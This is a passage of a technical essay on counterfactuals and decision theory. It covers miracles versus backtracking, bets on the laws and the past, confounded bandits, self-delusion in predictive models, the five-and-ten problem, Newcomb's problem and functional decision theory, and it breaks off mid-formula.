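The philosopher Cian Dorr nevertheless accepts that ordinary counterfactuals backtrack this far. The changes to the past might be microscopic. Lewis's alternative also sounds strange, since it implies that if you had skipped breakfast, a law of nature would have been false.

The short transition before the act matters too. In an example from Jonathan Bennett, a dam bursts and sweeps away the cars on the road below. If there had been no cars on the road at that moment, nobody would have died. But would there have been an inquiry into the disappearance of the cars? Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, shows that an intervention can give this absurd answer. Let E be 1 if cars enter the road, R be 1 if cars are on it a moment later, and I be 1 if there is an inquiry into vanished cars:

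I = E × (1 − R)

In the actual world E = 1, so do(R = 0) gives I = 1. Intervening on E avoids the mystery, since the cars then never reach the road. The natural reading of the supposition therefore changes the past a little, but not all the way back.

### Keeping the laws and the past

Gallow wants to avoid both miracles and backtracking. Suppose the world is deterministic and you choose option a over option b. Gallow starts from four plausible claims:

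- If you had not chosen a, no law of nature would have been violated.
- If you had not chosen a, the initial conditions would have been the same.
- If you had not chosen a, something that is actually true would have been false.
- If Q and R would both have held, so would anything they jointly entail.

These claims cannot all be true. By the first, second and fourth claims, everything entailed by the actual laws and initial conditions would still have been true. In a deterministic world, that includes every actual truth, so the third claim fails. Lewis gives up the first claim, Dorr the second, and Gallow the fourth.

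Gallow evaluates a counterfactual in any causal model that correctly describes part of the world. Let A be 1 if you choose a, M be 1 if there is a miracle, and C be 1 if the initial conditions are the actual ones. One model contains only A and M. Your choice doesn't influence whether there is a miracle, so setting A to 0 leaves M at 0. In a second model, which contains only A and C, C stays at 1.

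A model with all three variables would contain the assignment A = 0, M = 0, C = 1, in which the laws and the initial conditions hold but their consequence doesn't. Like Woodward, Gallow requires that the variables of a correct model can be fixed independently, so no correct model contains all three. The theory therefore doesn't determine whether the laws *and* the initial conditions would both have been the same. Here the assignment disqualifies the whole model because it is logically impossible, and no outside force could bring it about.

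Schwarz finds this unsatisfying, because two correct models of parts of the world ought to fit into a larger one. If a model included all three variables, setting A to 0 would have to result in a different past, a miracle or a logically impossible combination. Gallow answers that current models can't always be combined, and that developing models for overlapping variables is worthwhile. Schwarz thinks that successfully developing such models would undermine the proposal, since Gallow set out to avoid each of these three results.

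The smaller models also rely on a questionable step. If every nearby world where you choose b contains a miracle, your choice seems to influence M after all. Gallow replies that you could also have chosen a in slightly different ways, and on Lewis's view some of those require miracles too, so choosing a doesn't guarantee that no miracle occurs. This reply counts other worlds as relevant even when the supposition is already true. Schwarz objects that no world is more similar to the actual world than the actual world itself, so "closeness" here must measure something other than similarity.

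Schwarz also constructs a case in which the past seems to depend on a bet. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1, and is actually 1. If it is 1, a past disaster happens and you decline to bet that it never did. If it is 0 and the initial conditions are the same, the disaster never happens and you take the bet. Let L be 1 if unbroken laws of this form hold, whatever the number is, and let C be 1 if the initial conditions are the actual ones. Every combination of L, C and your bet B is possible, and the equation for winning is W = C × L × B. Since L and C are both 1, setting B to 1 means that you would have won, so the disaster would never have happened. Gallow at first rejected the equation, then accepted that it passes the published conditions, and proposed a stricter condition from earlier work, which requires an equation to also remain correct in the worlds reached by supposing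 its inputs. Schwarz thinks this is a strange demand, because a world with a miracle may have a different causal structure.

### Bets on the past and on the laws

The choice of reading also affects what it is rational to do, if one decides by asking what each option would bring about, as *causal decision theory* recommends. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised bets that exploit this. In Gallow's version, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and never violated, and that the initial conditions were c. You have to choose between two bets:

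| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

First let the proposition be that there are no miracles. You are certain of this, so you expect $10 from a and $1 from b. But if you take a, Lewis's account implies that taking b would have required a miracle and won you $11. If you take b, it implies that taking a would have required a miracle and won you nothing. Either way b looks better by $1, so the theory recommends b. Backtracking avoids this mistake but makes the corresponding one if the proposition is that the initial conditions were c. Gallow's theory recommends a in both cases.

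It gives no recommendation if the proposition is that there are no miracles *and* the initial conditions were c. Schwarz asks how it could be rational to accept a bet on each part but not a single bet equivalent to the two together. Gallow replies with the example of a coin that you flip in order to bet. It can be reasonable to bet that the coin won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will land neither heads nor tails. This shows that the inference from separate bets to a joint bet can fail, but not that it fails for the laws and the past.

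Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a bet that defeats Lewis's reading even though it is about the past. Let P say that yesterday's state of the universe, combined with the actual laws, guarantees that you won't raise your arm. You are certain of determinism and face these payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Don't raise it | $1 | −$10 |

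If your choice can't change P, raising your arm is better by $9 whether P is true or false. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1, and if you don't, P is true and you win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down. Keeping the laws and changing the past gives the right answer here, but Kment constructs a parallel case against that approach. The proposition in the new case is about the *actual* state of the universe yesterday, combined with whatever the laws are. On a theory that keeps the laws fixed, this proposition doesn't depend on your choice, so you should raise your arm.

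In Ahmed's bet on the laws, you want to say something true, and you can either assert or deny a deterministic theory T that you are confident is correct. Suppose that asserting T would be true. Then T and the past together lead to your asserting it. On Lewis's reading, if you had denied T, the past would have been the same, so T would have been false and your denial true. Denying T therefore always looks at least as good as asserting it, however confident you are in T.

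Kment's solution is to hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. If an option is incompatible with those facts, Kment doesn't look for the nearest world in which it happens anyway. You evaluate each option on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it:

U(A) = Σ_b P(b | A is possible) · V(A, b)

Here b is a complete description of the unaffected facts, and V(A, b) is the value of the outcome that A and b determine. If you suppose that you raise your arm, you keep only the descriptions that allow this, and P is false in all of them. Raising your arm is worth −$1, while leaving it down is worth $1.

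The rule can give a different answer from Ahmed's about the bet on the laws. Suppose there is a 60% probability that T is correct and the past guarantees that you deny it, and a 10% probability that T is correct and the past guarantees that you assert it. In the remaining 30%, T is false and you could do either. Asserting T is possible only in the second and third cases, so the assertion would be true with probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. Denying T is possible only in the first and third cases, so the denial would be true with probability 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Under the rule, you should then deny a theory you consider 70% likely. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that a person who only wants to speak the truth should assert what is probably true.

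In the forest example, the rule means discarding contexts. Suppose the arsonist who prefers thunderstorms is certain that the context determines whether he drops the match. To evaluate not dropping it, he keeps only the contexts with U_M = 0, so the probability of a fire is 0.17, the same as for an observer. If he thinks the context only makes his choice very likely, both options are possible in every context, and the probability is 0.4, as under do(MD = 0). It stays at 0.4 however close he comes to certainty, and drops to 0.17 only when he is certain.

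Kment considers such a jump in another decision problem and defends it. The value of an option depends on probabilities calculated on the assumption that the option is possible, and those probabilities change abruptly when you become certain that the facts determine your choice. This explains where the jump comes from, but a critic can take it as a reason not to assume that the option is possible.

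Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson respond to Ahmed differently. They propose that, when evaluating an option, you ignore any outcome you are certain it could produce only by violating the laws. They also consider Daniel Nolan's idea that the closest world can keep both the past and the laws even when these rule out the act, which makes that world logically impossible. Kment objects with a bet that adds a coin, which was tossed yesterday and landed heads with probability 0.4. Raising your arm wins if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and not raising it wins if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Since raising your arm means that P is false, it wins with probability 0.4, while not raising it wins with probability 0.6. Either option could win or lose without violating the laws, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing and still recommends raising your arm.

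James Joyce instead holds that if the laws and the past determine your act, you aren't really facing a choice, so you should evaluate your options assuming that your act isn't determined in this way. Kment doubts that such determination rules out a real choice, because the past might determine what you do by determining that you make a genuine decision to do it.

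## An agent's own action as an intervention

Anyone who makes a choice considers at least one option they will not take. Modellers can represent the choice in two ways, only one of which makes the rejected option an impossible assignment.

### A decision with or without an equation

An *influence diagram* is a causal graph with nodes for ordinary variables, for an agent's decisions, and for what the agent values. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when choosing. A decision has a range of options but no structural function until a *policy* supplies one. The policy assigns an option, or a probability for each option, to every possible observation.

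Suppose the arsonist decides whether to drop the match (MD), so we remove U_M and the equation MD = U_M from the model. The remaining variables U_L, L, MD and FF have 16 assignments. Four of them satisfy L = U_L and FF = max(L, MD), one for each combination of weather and choice, so both options are possible in every context. If the arsonist can see whether lightning strikes, he has four policies. Once he adopts one, such as MD = L, the model is an ordinary SCM with two solutions, and keeping the match when lightning strikes becomes impossible.

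In the ordinary SCM, MD = U_M holds from the start. If U_M = 1, the arsonist will drop the match, and evaluating the alternative requires do(MD = 0), which replaces that equation. The advantage of this model is that it includes how his choice depends on his mood and how his mood correlates with the weather, both of which an outsider needs to predict what he will do.

Neither U_M nor its equation represents what the arsonist is trying to achieve. *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) discusses this problem using a heater as an example. Let W be 1 in warm weather, H be 1 if the heater is on, and T be 1 if the room is warm, with T = max(W, H). The room is always warm, and the heater is on exactly when the weather is cold, although W does not affect H in the model. A variable for the agent's purpose would respond to T and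 control H, so adding it would create a loop.

Compagno and Zennaro instead pair the model with a copy in which the agent does nothing. The temperature in the copy is T₀ = W, and the agent follows H = 1 − T₀, turning on the heater if the room would otherwise be cold. This avoids the loop because T₀ and T are different variables. The agent responds to a cold room that exists only in the copy, so it never appears in the records. The method assumes that the agent knows the causal graph and acts before the weather changes.

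### Two rules for choosing

*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an option by conditioning on it, and causal decision theory evaluates it as an intervention. If u(o) is the value of outcome o, the two formulas are:

Evidential value of a = Σ_o P(o | a) · u(o)
Causal value of a = Σ_o P(o | do(a)) · u(o)

Causal decision theory also has versions that use closest worlds, which were the target of Ahmed's bets on the laws of nature.

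The arsonist who prefers thunderstorms would earn 7 for dropping a match, but he owns a cabin in the forest worth 10 to him. With the earlier probabilities, the forest burns on 17% of the nights when he drops no match, but it would burn on 40% of all nights if someone always prevented him from dropping one.

| | Drop the match | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 7 | 0 |
| P(the cabin survives), conditioning | 0 | 0.83 |
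| P(the cabin survives), intervening | 0 | 0.6 |
| Evidential value | 7 | 8.3 |
| Causal value | 7 | 6 |

The evidential rule recommends keeping the match, because the nights when he keeps it are usually clear. But keeping it doesn't clear the sky, so causal decision theorists recommend taking the money. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) repeats an example from Pearl with the same structure: visits to the doctor are correlated with illness, but staying away doesn't make anyone healthier. The rules also disagree in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice.

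A defender of the evidential rule can reply that the arsonist knows more than the records contain, since he can notice his own mood. A lemma from Schulte and Poupart supports this reply. If X includes all the direct causes of an action A, then P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a). So an agent who knows everything that directly influences his choice gets the same answer from both rules.

In the forest, though, the conditional probability is undefined when U_M = 1, because MD is then never 0. The lemma helps only if the causes do not fully determine the action. If the arsonist acted against his mood on one night in ten, whatever the weather, the probability of a fire when U_M = 1 and he keeps the match would be 0.75 under both rules.

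### Whether deliberate acts are interventions

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that the two theories share a principle of choice but disagree about whether deciding is in fact an intervention. Someone who thinks it is calculates with the submodel, while someone who thinks it is one more effect of the agent's character and circumstances calculates with the original model. On this view, the arsonist's question is partly empirical. His records come from nights when he followed his mood. If careful deliberation breaks the link between his mood and the match, forests should burn on 40% of the nights when he deliberates and keeps the match, compared with 17% if the link survives.

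Pearl instead distinguishes an *act* from an *action*. An act is behaviour seen from outside, which other people can predict and treat as evidence about the agent's motives. An action is an option as the agent sees it while deliberating, and by definition it isn't evidence of anything. This distinction explains why the arsonist and a detective can use different models of the same match. But because it is a matter of definition, it doesn't show that the arsonist should ignore what he knows about his own habits.

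In 2016, Christopher Hitchcock kept Meek and Glymour's idea of understanding causal decision theory through interventions and extended it to agents who consult crystal balls or meet time travellers. One can also use do(a) to compare options without believing that deliberation interrupts any mechanism. The intervention is then part of the method of evaluation, and it remains open whether that method is good.

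The dispute assumes that we can tell which events in the world are interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show that this is hard. We might naturally count an action as do(MD = 0) if it stops the match and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. The model predicts that the forest will then burn with probability 0.4. If someone confiscates the arsonist's matches and the forest burns 60% of the time, a defender of the model can say that the confiscation must also have changed the lightning or the way fires start, so it wasn't do(MD = 0).

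Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this natural reading, every causal model that fits the undisturbed system also makes correct predictions about interventions, because any action that would refute the model doesn't count as an intervention. Their proof is for causal Bayesian networks, which use conditional probabilities in place of structural functions, but they think the same considerations apply to SCMs. They also prove that any reading with four intuitively attractive properties is circular in this way, so a modeller who wants testable predictions must give up at least one of them.

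The ranger could avoid the circle by deciding in advance that confiscation counts as do(MD = 0). The model could then fail, but a failure wouldn't show whether the equations or the ranger's decision was wrong. The same uncertainty affects every experiment in which an agent tests a causal model by acting.

A robot's actions also don't come labelled with the variables they change. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, represents an action as a change to the whole state of the world and asks when it behaves like an intervention. His example is a robot arm that arranges dominoes before pushing one of them. Interventions on independent mechanisms, such as placing barriers in two different gaps, give the same result in either order. When two interventions set the same variable, such as one domino's position, the later one overwrites the earlier. A robot could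 check both properties by trial, but an action can pass these checks and still have side effects, as when the patrols that stop the arsonist also stamp out small fires.

### The two-machine casino

An agent that doesn't know what influences its choices can sometimes do better than either decision rule suggests. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Let D be 1 if a gambler is drunk and B be 1 if the machines' lights are blinking. Each has probability 1/2, independently of the other. Without realising it, gamblers choose a machine X by the equation

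X = D xor B

where 0 stands for M1 and 1 for M2. The machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and adjust the chance of winning:

| D | B | Machine the gambler is drawn to | P(win) on M1 | P(win) on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time on either machine. The law requires a payout rate of 30%, so state inspectors pay gamblers to play a machine chosen at random and measure exactly 30% on both. For both machines, P(Y = 1 | X = x) = 0.15 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = 0.30, where X is the machine played and Y = 1 is a win, so the machines rank equally under either decision rule.

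Now suppose a gambler pauses before playing, notes which machine she was about to use, and plays the other one. Her chance of winning is 0.50 in the first two rows and 0.40 in the last two, or 0.45 on average. She doesn't need to know anything about D or B. Bareinboim and colleagues call the rule behind this the *regret decision criterion*. If x is the machine she was about to play, she chooses the machine a with the highest

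E(Y_{X=a} | X = x)

This is a counterfactual quantity, and her play is an impossible assignment in the original model. If she is sober and the lights are off, the equation gives X = 0, but she plays M2, so X = 1. The other three contexts are similar, because she always plays the machine that the equation doesn't select.

Splitting X into an intention I = D xor B and a play X removes the impossibility. Ordinary gamblers follow X = I, and she follows X = 1 − I, so her play satisfies every equation of the new model. Her intention still satisfies I = D xor B, so it carries useful information about D and B.

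A second set of payouts from the same paper makes the two decision rules disagree:

| D | B | Machine the gambler is drawn to | P(win) on M1 | P(win) on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | M1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | M2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | M2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | M1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Conditioning favours M1, because the gamblers who usually play it win 40% of the time, while those who usually play M2 win 15%. Intervening favours M2, which has a win rate of 37.5%, compared with 35% for M1. A gambler who always does the opposite of what she intended wins 60% of the time when drawn to M1 and 30% when drawn to M2, an average of 45%.

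Causal decision theory can still handle this case. Once the gambler has noted her intention, she can use P(Y | do(X = a), I = x) to choose the right action. The mistake is to leave out her intention, which she could have known.

The simulations point the same way. In a *bandit* problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, and its *regret* is the reward it loses by not always making the best choice. Bareinboim and colleagues compared versions of Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one given the results so far. The average regrets after 1,000 rounds were:

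| Algorithm | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the intention | 150 | 84 |
| Treats the intention as an observed variable | 11 | 13 |
| Also uses records of ordinary gamblers | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from recording the intention. The records help because they already contain the payout for following the intention, so the algorithm mainly has to learn the payout for not following it. In the first casino, an algorithm that ignores the intention loses about 0.15 per round for as long as it plays, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls linear regret.

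Schulte and Poupart doubt that artificial agents have this problem when they learn from their own trials. They argue that such an agent knows the causes of its own actions, so no hidden factor can influence both its choice and its reward. In their example, an injury affects both a hockey player's decision to shoot and her chance of scoring. She knows whether she is injured, but a coach who learns by watching her may not. The argument is convincing for a program that chooses at random or from recorded inputs, but the casino is designed for agents who don't know what causes their choices.

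The method also requires permission to act against the intention. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that overruling the decision of a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical. In those cases, the data the method needs may not exist.

### Which counterfactuals an agent can measure

The gambler can measure a counterfactual quantity because she records her intention before acting. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out how far this method extends. They assume that each mechanism can operate only once on a given person or in a given round. They also allow an experimenter to change the value that one mechanism receives without erasing the person's natural choice. For example, an experimenter can change a car's colour in a video before an AI system processes it, without changing the real car or its driver.

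To apply their criterion, one lists the outcomes of interest and every variable that influences them, and notes which intervention each is under. If the same variable appears under two different interventions, no experiment can sample the outcomes together. Otherwise an experiment can, provided the experimenter can control each mechanism's inputs separately.

In the casino, the combination of Y_{X=a} and the intended X passes this test. Adding the outcome of the intended play makes it fail, because Y would appear twice. So the gambler can learn how often switching wins when she is drawn to M1, but she can't play M1, lose, and then find out whether M2 would have paid in the same round. Schulte and Poupart call this last question a *hindsight* query and also conclude that answering it requires more than conditional probabilities.

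An agent can sometimes gain by measuring more than its intention. In an example from Raghavan and Bareinboim, a woman wants to limit her time on a social media platform that exploits her habits. She can use it on a desktop or a phone, and the device affects both the advertisements she sees and her chance of staying within her limit.

| Strategy | Chance of staying within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 0.65 |
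| Ignore it and choose the better device on average | 0.70 |
| Note her inclination, then choose | 0.75 |
| Also log in on a random device to see the advertisements, then choose | 0.80 |

The advertisements contain more information about what the platform has inferred about her. The last strategy works only if the brief login affects nothing but the advertisements, which is a strong assumption for someone trying to avoid the platform. Raghavan and Bareinboim acknowledge that their method needs a causal graph and that this kind of experiment isn't always feasible.

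### Models that treat their own output as evidence

An artificial agent can also make the opposite mistake, inferring too much from its own action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert, but not on the location of the prize, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

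If the model then takes the expert's place, it chooses a box at random and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. The prediction would be correct if the expert had chosen the box, because the expert's choice depends on where the prize is. But the model chose at random, so the right probability is 1/2.

The remedy is to condition on what the world does and to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The symbol ∝ means that one rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

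Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)
Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability of the action under each hypothesis about θ. It provides evidence about θ if an expert who knew θ chose the action, but not if the model chose it without knowing θ.

Ortega and colleagues also test a bandit with five options. The best option pays with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert picks the best one with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose the model starts with no information, tries option 3, and gets nothing:

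| | Probability that option 3 is the best |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.2 |
| After it, conditioning on the action | 0.33 |
| After it, treating the action as an intervention | 0.08 |

Under conditioning, the failure makes the model *more* confident in option 3, because its own choice is treated like an expert's recommendation. In one run, the model chose option 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although that option won only five times and option 1 was the best. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong option, while all three intervening runs moved towards the right one. Three runs of each kind only illustrate the difference, but it follows from the formulas.

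For a language model, θ can be whatever the writers of its training text knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In human text, such a name is evidence that the writer knew who the author was. The model may therefore process its own guess as if it were evidence and build on it in the next sentences. If the prompt contained the author's name, this problem would not arise, because θ would no longer be hidden.

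Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, in which the model acts, an expert reveals what they would have done in its place, and training adjusts the model towards the expert's action. The expert must be available during training. They considered the problem open when only recordings are available. When the model departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what would happen next, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a situation with a different θ.

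Douglas and colleagues propose retraining the model on the results of its own actions, a remedy that needs no expert. In the box example, those results would show that its choices find the prize only half the time. They prove that repeated retraining removes self-delusion and reduces a related problem, in which the model predicts that its future actions will be as bad as those in its training data.

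Their example of the related problem is a three-round game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then choose two more diamonds and win.

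Repeatedly retraining the model to imitate the winners of its own games raises its probability of starting with a diamond from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3, then to 4/5, and so on towards 1. Douglas and colleagues confirmed both problems and the remedy by training small models on simple games. They suggest this is one reason language models become more capable when AI companies fine-tune them on their own outputs to make assistants.

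Later work has found a similar pattern in long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports *self-conditioning*, in which language models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. Asking the models to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent steps in the context helped considerably, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older steps. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models are affected too, but the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering.

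Self-delusion could explain this, because in human text, earlier mistakes are evidence of a careless writer who will make more. But the models may just be copying a pattern in their context, and the two explanations predict much the same errors.

### What capable agents must have learned

An agent that treats its actions as interventions needs some causal knowledge to predict their effects. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent which adapts well to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. They model the task as an influence diagram with a single decision. The changes are interventions on the environment's variables and random mixtures of those interventions. The agent can adopt a different policy for each change.

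The theorem's two main assumptions are that the decision does not affect the other variables that matter for the agent's utility, and that no single decision is best under every change. In almost all environments that meet these assumptions, the optimal policies for all the changes, taken together, determine the causal graph and the probabilities of the variables that influence utility. If the policies are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model.

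An agent's choices can reveal its causal model. Suppose a ranger must decide whether to evacuate a village near the forest. Her loss is 1 if she evacuates and 4 if there is a fire while the villagers are still there, so she should evacuate if the probability of a fire is above 1/4. With probability q someone sets the forest alight, do(FF = 1), and otherwise someone stops the arsonist, do(MD = 0). If she assigns probability p to a fire under do(MD = 0), the total probability of a fire is q + (1 − q) · p. If she starts to evacuate when q reaches 1/6, then p must be 0.1. An observer can therefore infer what she expects to happen without a match by watching her decisions at different values of q.

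The theorem depends mainly on the requirement to adapt, because a ranger who only has to do well in the undisturbed forest could manage without knowing what an intervention would do. To do well under every intervention, she must also be right about combinations of values that never occur without one. But she doesn't need a full SCM. The theorem recovers only the probabilities of outcomes under interventions and, as with the two models of the drug, these probabilities can leave the answers to counterfactual questions undetermined.

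In 2025, Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt proved a related result for agents whose actions change the environment. If such an agent can pursue goals with many steps, and its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible, then its policy contains an approximate model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed.

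An experimenter can extract the model by having the agent choose between two goals. The first is to make an action produce a certain result at most k times in n attempts, and the second is to make it do so more than k times. If the action produces the result 70% of the time and n is 100, a good agent switches from the second goal to the first as k rises past about 70. Longer goals, with more attempts, give a more precise estimate of the probability. An agent that only pursues immediate goals need not have learned such a model.

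Both theorems show that someone could reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent stores the model in a separate component or consults it when deciding. The 2025 result depends on the agent seeing the whole state, so it doesn't apply to environments like the casino, where hidden factors influence both the gambler's inclination and her winnings.

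## Agents that can work out their own action

A robot with a copy of its own source code can, in principle, calculate what it is going to do. Suppose a robot takes the arsonist's place. For every observation, its program returns 1 (drop the match) or 0 (keep it), and MD is the value the program returns. If the program returns 1, a ranger can still force MD = 0 by grabbing the robot's arm, so do(MD = 0) breaks a causal equation, just as it did for the arsonist.

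A robot choosing an action has to consider what would happen if its own program returned 0. What a given program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 7 and 5. If it returns 1, nobody can make the same program return 0 for the same input. A computer that displays 0 has malfunctioned or is running a different program. Philosophers call a counterfactual that starts from a logical or mathematical impossibility a *counterpossible*.

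### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. Let A be the amount it takes and M the money it ends up with, so M = A. The agent knows this equation and its own program. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5, then M = x, and if A = 10, then M = y", and takes the note with the higher proven value.

The problem arises because "if P, then Q" in ordinary logic is a *material conditional*, which is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes the $5, the statement "if A = 10, then M = 0" is true because A is not 10. So an agent that can prove it won't take the $10 can also prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing.

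This proof can even cause the choice that makes it correct. Let S be the statement "if A = 5, then M = 5, and if A = 10, then M = 0", and suppose S is the first statement the agent tries to prove:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent finds it, compares 5 with 0, and takes the $5.
2. A and M are then both 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is true because A is not 10.
3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent can prove this much by reading its own program.
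4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system of arithmetic that proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" also proves S. So S has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but a version of the theorem covers such searches if the limit is high enough. The agent has proved nothing false. It could also have proved "if A = 10, then M = 10", but it stopped at S. If it had started with the statement "if A = 5, then M = 0, and if A = 10, then M = 10", the same argument would have led it to take the $10 for an equally bad reason.

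An agent that uses do(A = 10) avoids this problem. The intervention keeps the equation M = A, so M = 10. The structural function for M gives an output for A = 10 even if the agent never takes that action. The truth of the material conditional depends only on the actual values, A = 5 and M = 5. Counterfactuals became vacuous in the same way when a modeller deleted all the impossible worlds from the forest. Conditional probability doesn't help either, because P(M = 10 | A = 10) is undefined for an agent that is certain it will take the $5.

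One repair keeps the proofs and adds a rule that the agent must do anything it proves it won't do. The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. Because the agent can't rule out that this rule will apply, a proof of S no longer guarantees that it takes the $5, and the argument fails at its first step.

But the rule allows a similar argument. Suppose a troll destroys a bridge under anyone who crosses it only because of this rule. If the agent could prove that the bridge will collapse if it crosses, only the rule could make it cross, and the troll would destroy the bridge if it did. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it has a proof. The agent therefore doesn't cross, even though the bridge is safe.

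Interventions on the action can also mislead an agent when something in the world checks whether it followed its program. Let O be the program's output, with A = O, and let an inspector confiscate the money if A and O differ. If O is 5, then do(A = 10) leaves O at 5, so the inspector confiscates the money and M is 0. An agent that expects to take the $5 therefore concludes again that the $10 is worthless, although the inspector never has reason to act. Intervening on O instead, with do(O = 10), also makes A equal 10 and gives M = 10.

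### Newcomb's problem

The choice between intervening on the action and intervening on the output matters most in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

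*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts that Nozick found two seemingly valid arguments with opposite conclusions. One is that an agent who takes both boxes will most likely find the opaque box empty, because the predictor expected this choice. The other is that the predictor has already finished its work, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes concrete versions of the problem to rebut philosophers who doubt that anyone could set it up. If the agent is a program, the predictor can run a copy of it beforehand.

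Three variables are enough for a model. G is the agent's program, which takes either one box (G = 1) or both (G = 2). A is the number of boxes the agent takes, and R is the number the predictor expects:

A = G
R = G in 99% of cases, and otherwise the other number

An exogenous variable, independent of G, decides whether the predictor makes a mistake. Let p be the probability that the opaque box is full, as the agent sees it before choosing. The expected winnings in dollars are:

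| Method | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on A | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Intervene on A | 1,000,000 × p | 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 |

In the first row, taking one box is evidence that the program is a one-boxer, so the box is full with probability 0.99. If the program takes both, the box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected payoff is $10,000 plus the certain $1,000. Conditioning favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In the second row, the intervention cuts the link between G and A, so the choice is no longer evidence about R. Taking both boxes is then better by $1,000 for every value of p.

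If the agent runs the one-boxing program and the predictor was right, the agent wins $1,001,000 under do(A = 2). In this assignment G = 1 and A = 2, so the program takes one box while the agent that runs it takes two. A causal decision theorist needs this assignment to claim that a one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind.

Defenders of two-boxing can point out that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always recommend taking both. One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Two-boxers usually answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that each agent should make the best of the boxes it faces.

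### Intervening on the program's output

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) agrees with causal decision theory that an agent should evaluate its options by intervening, but moves the intervention upstream. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented it in 2018, and Soares and Benjamin Levinstein developed it further in 2020. In the model, it requires a variable O for the value that the program returns:

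O = the value that G returns
A = O
R = O in 99% of cases, and otherwise the other number

The predictor computed O in advance, and the agent computes it when it chooses. Intervening on O therefore changes both the action and the prediction, so do(O = 1) is worth $990,000 and do(O = 2) is worth $11,000.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, writes both rules in terms of imaging, the operation that moves probability to the closest worlds:

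Causal value of a = Σ_s P(s ‖ a) · V(a, s)
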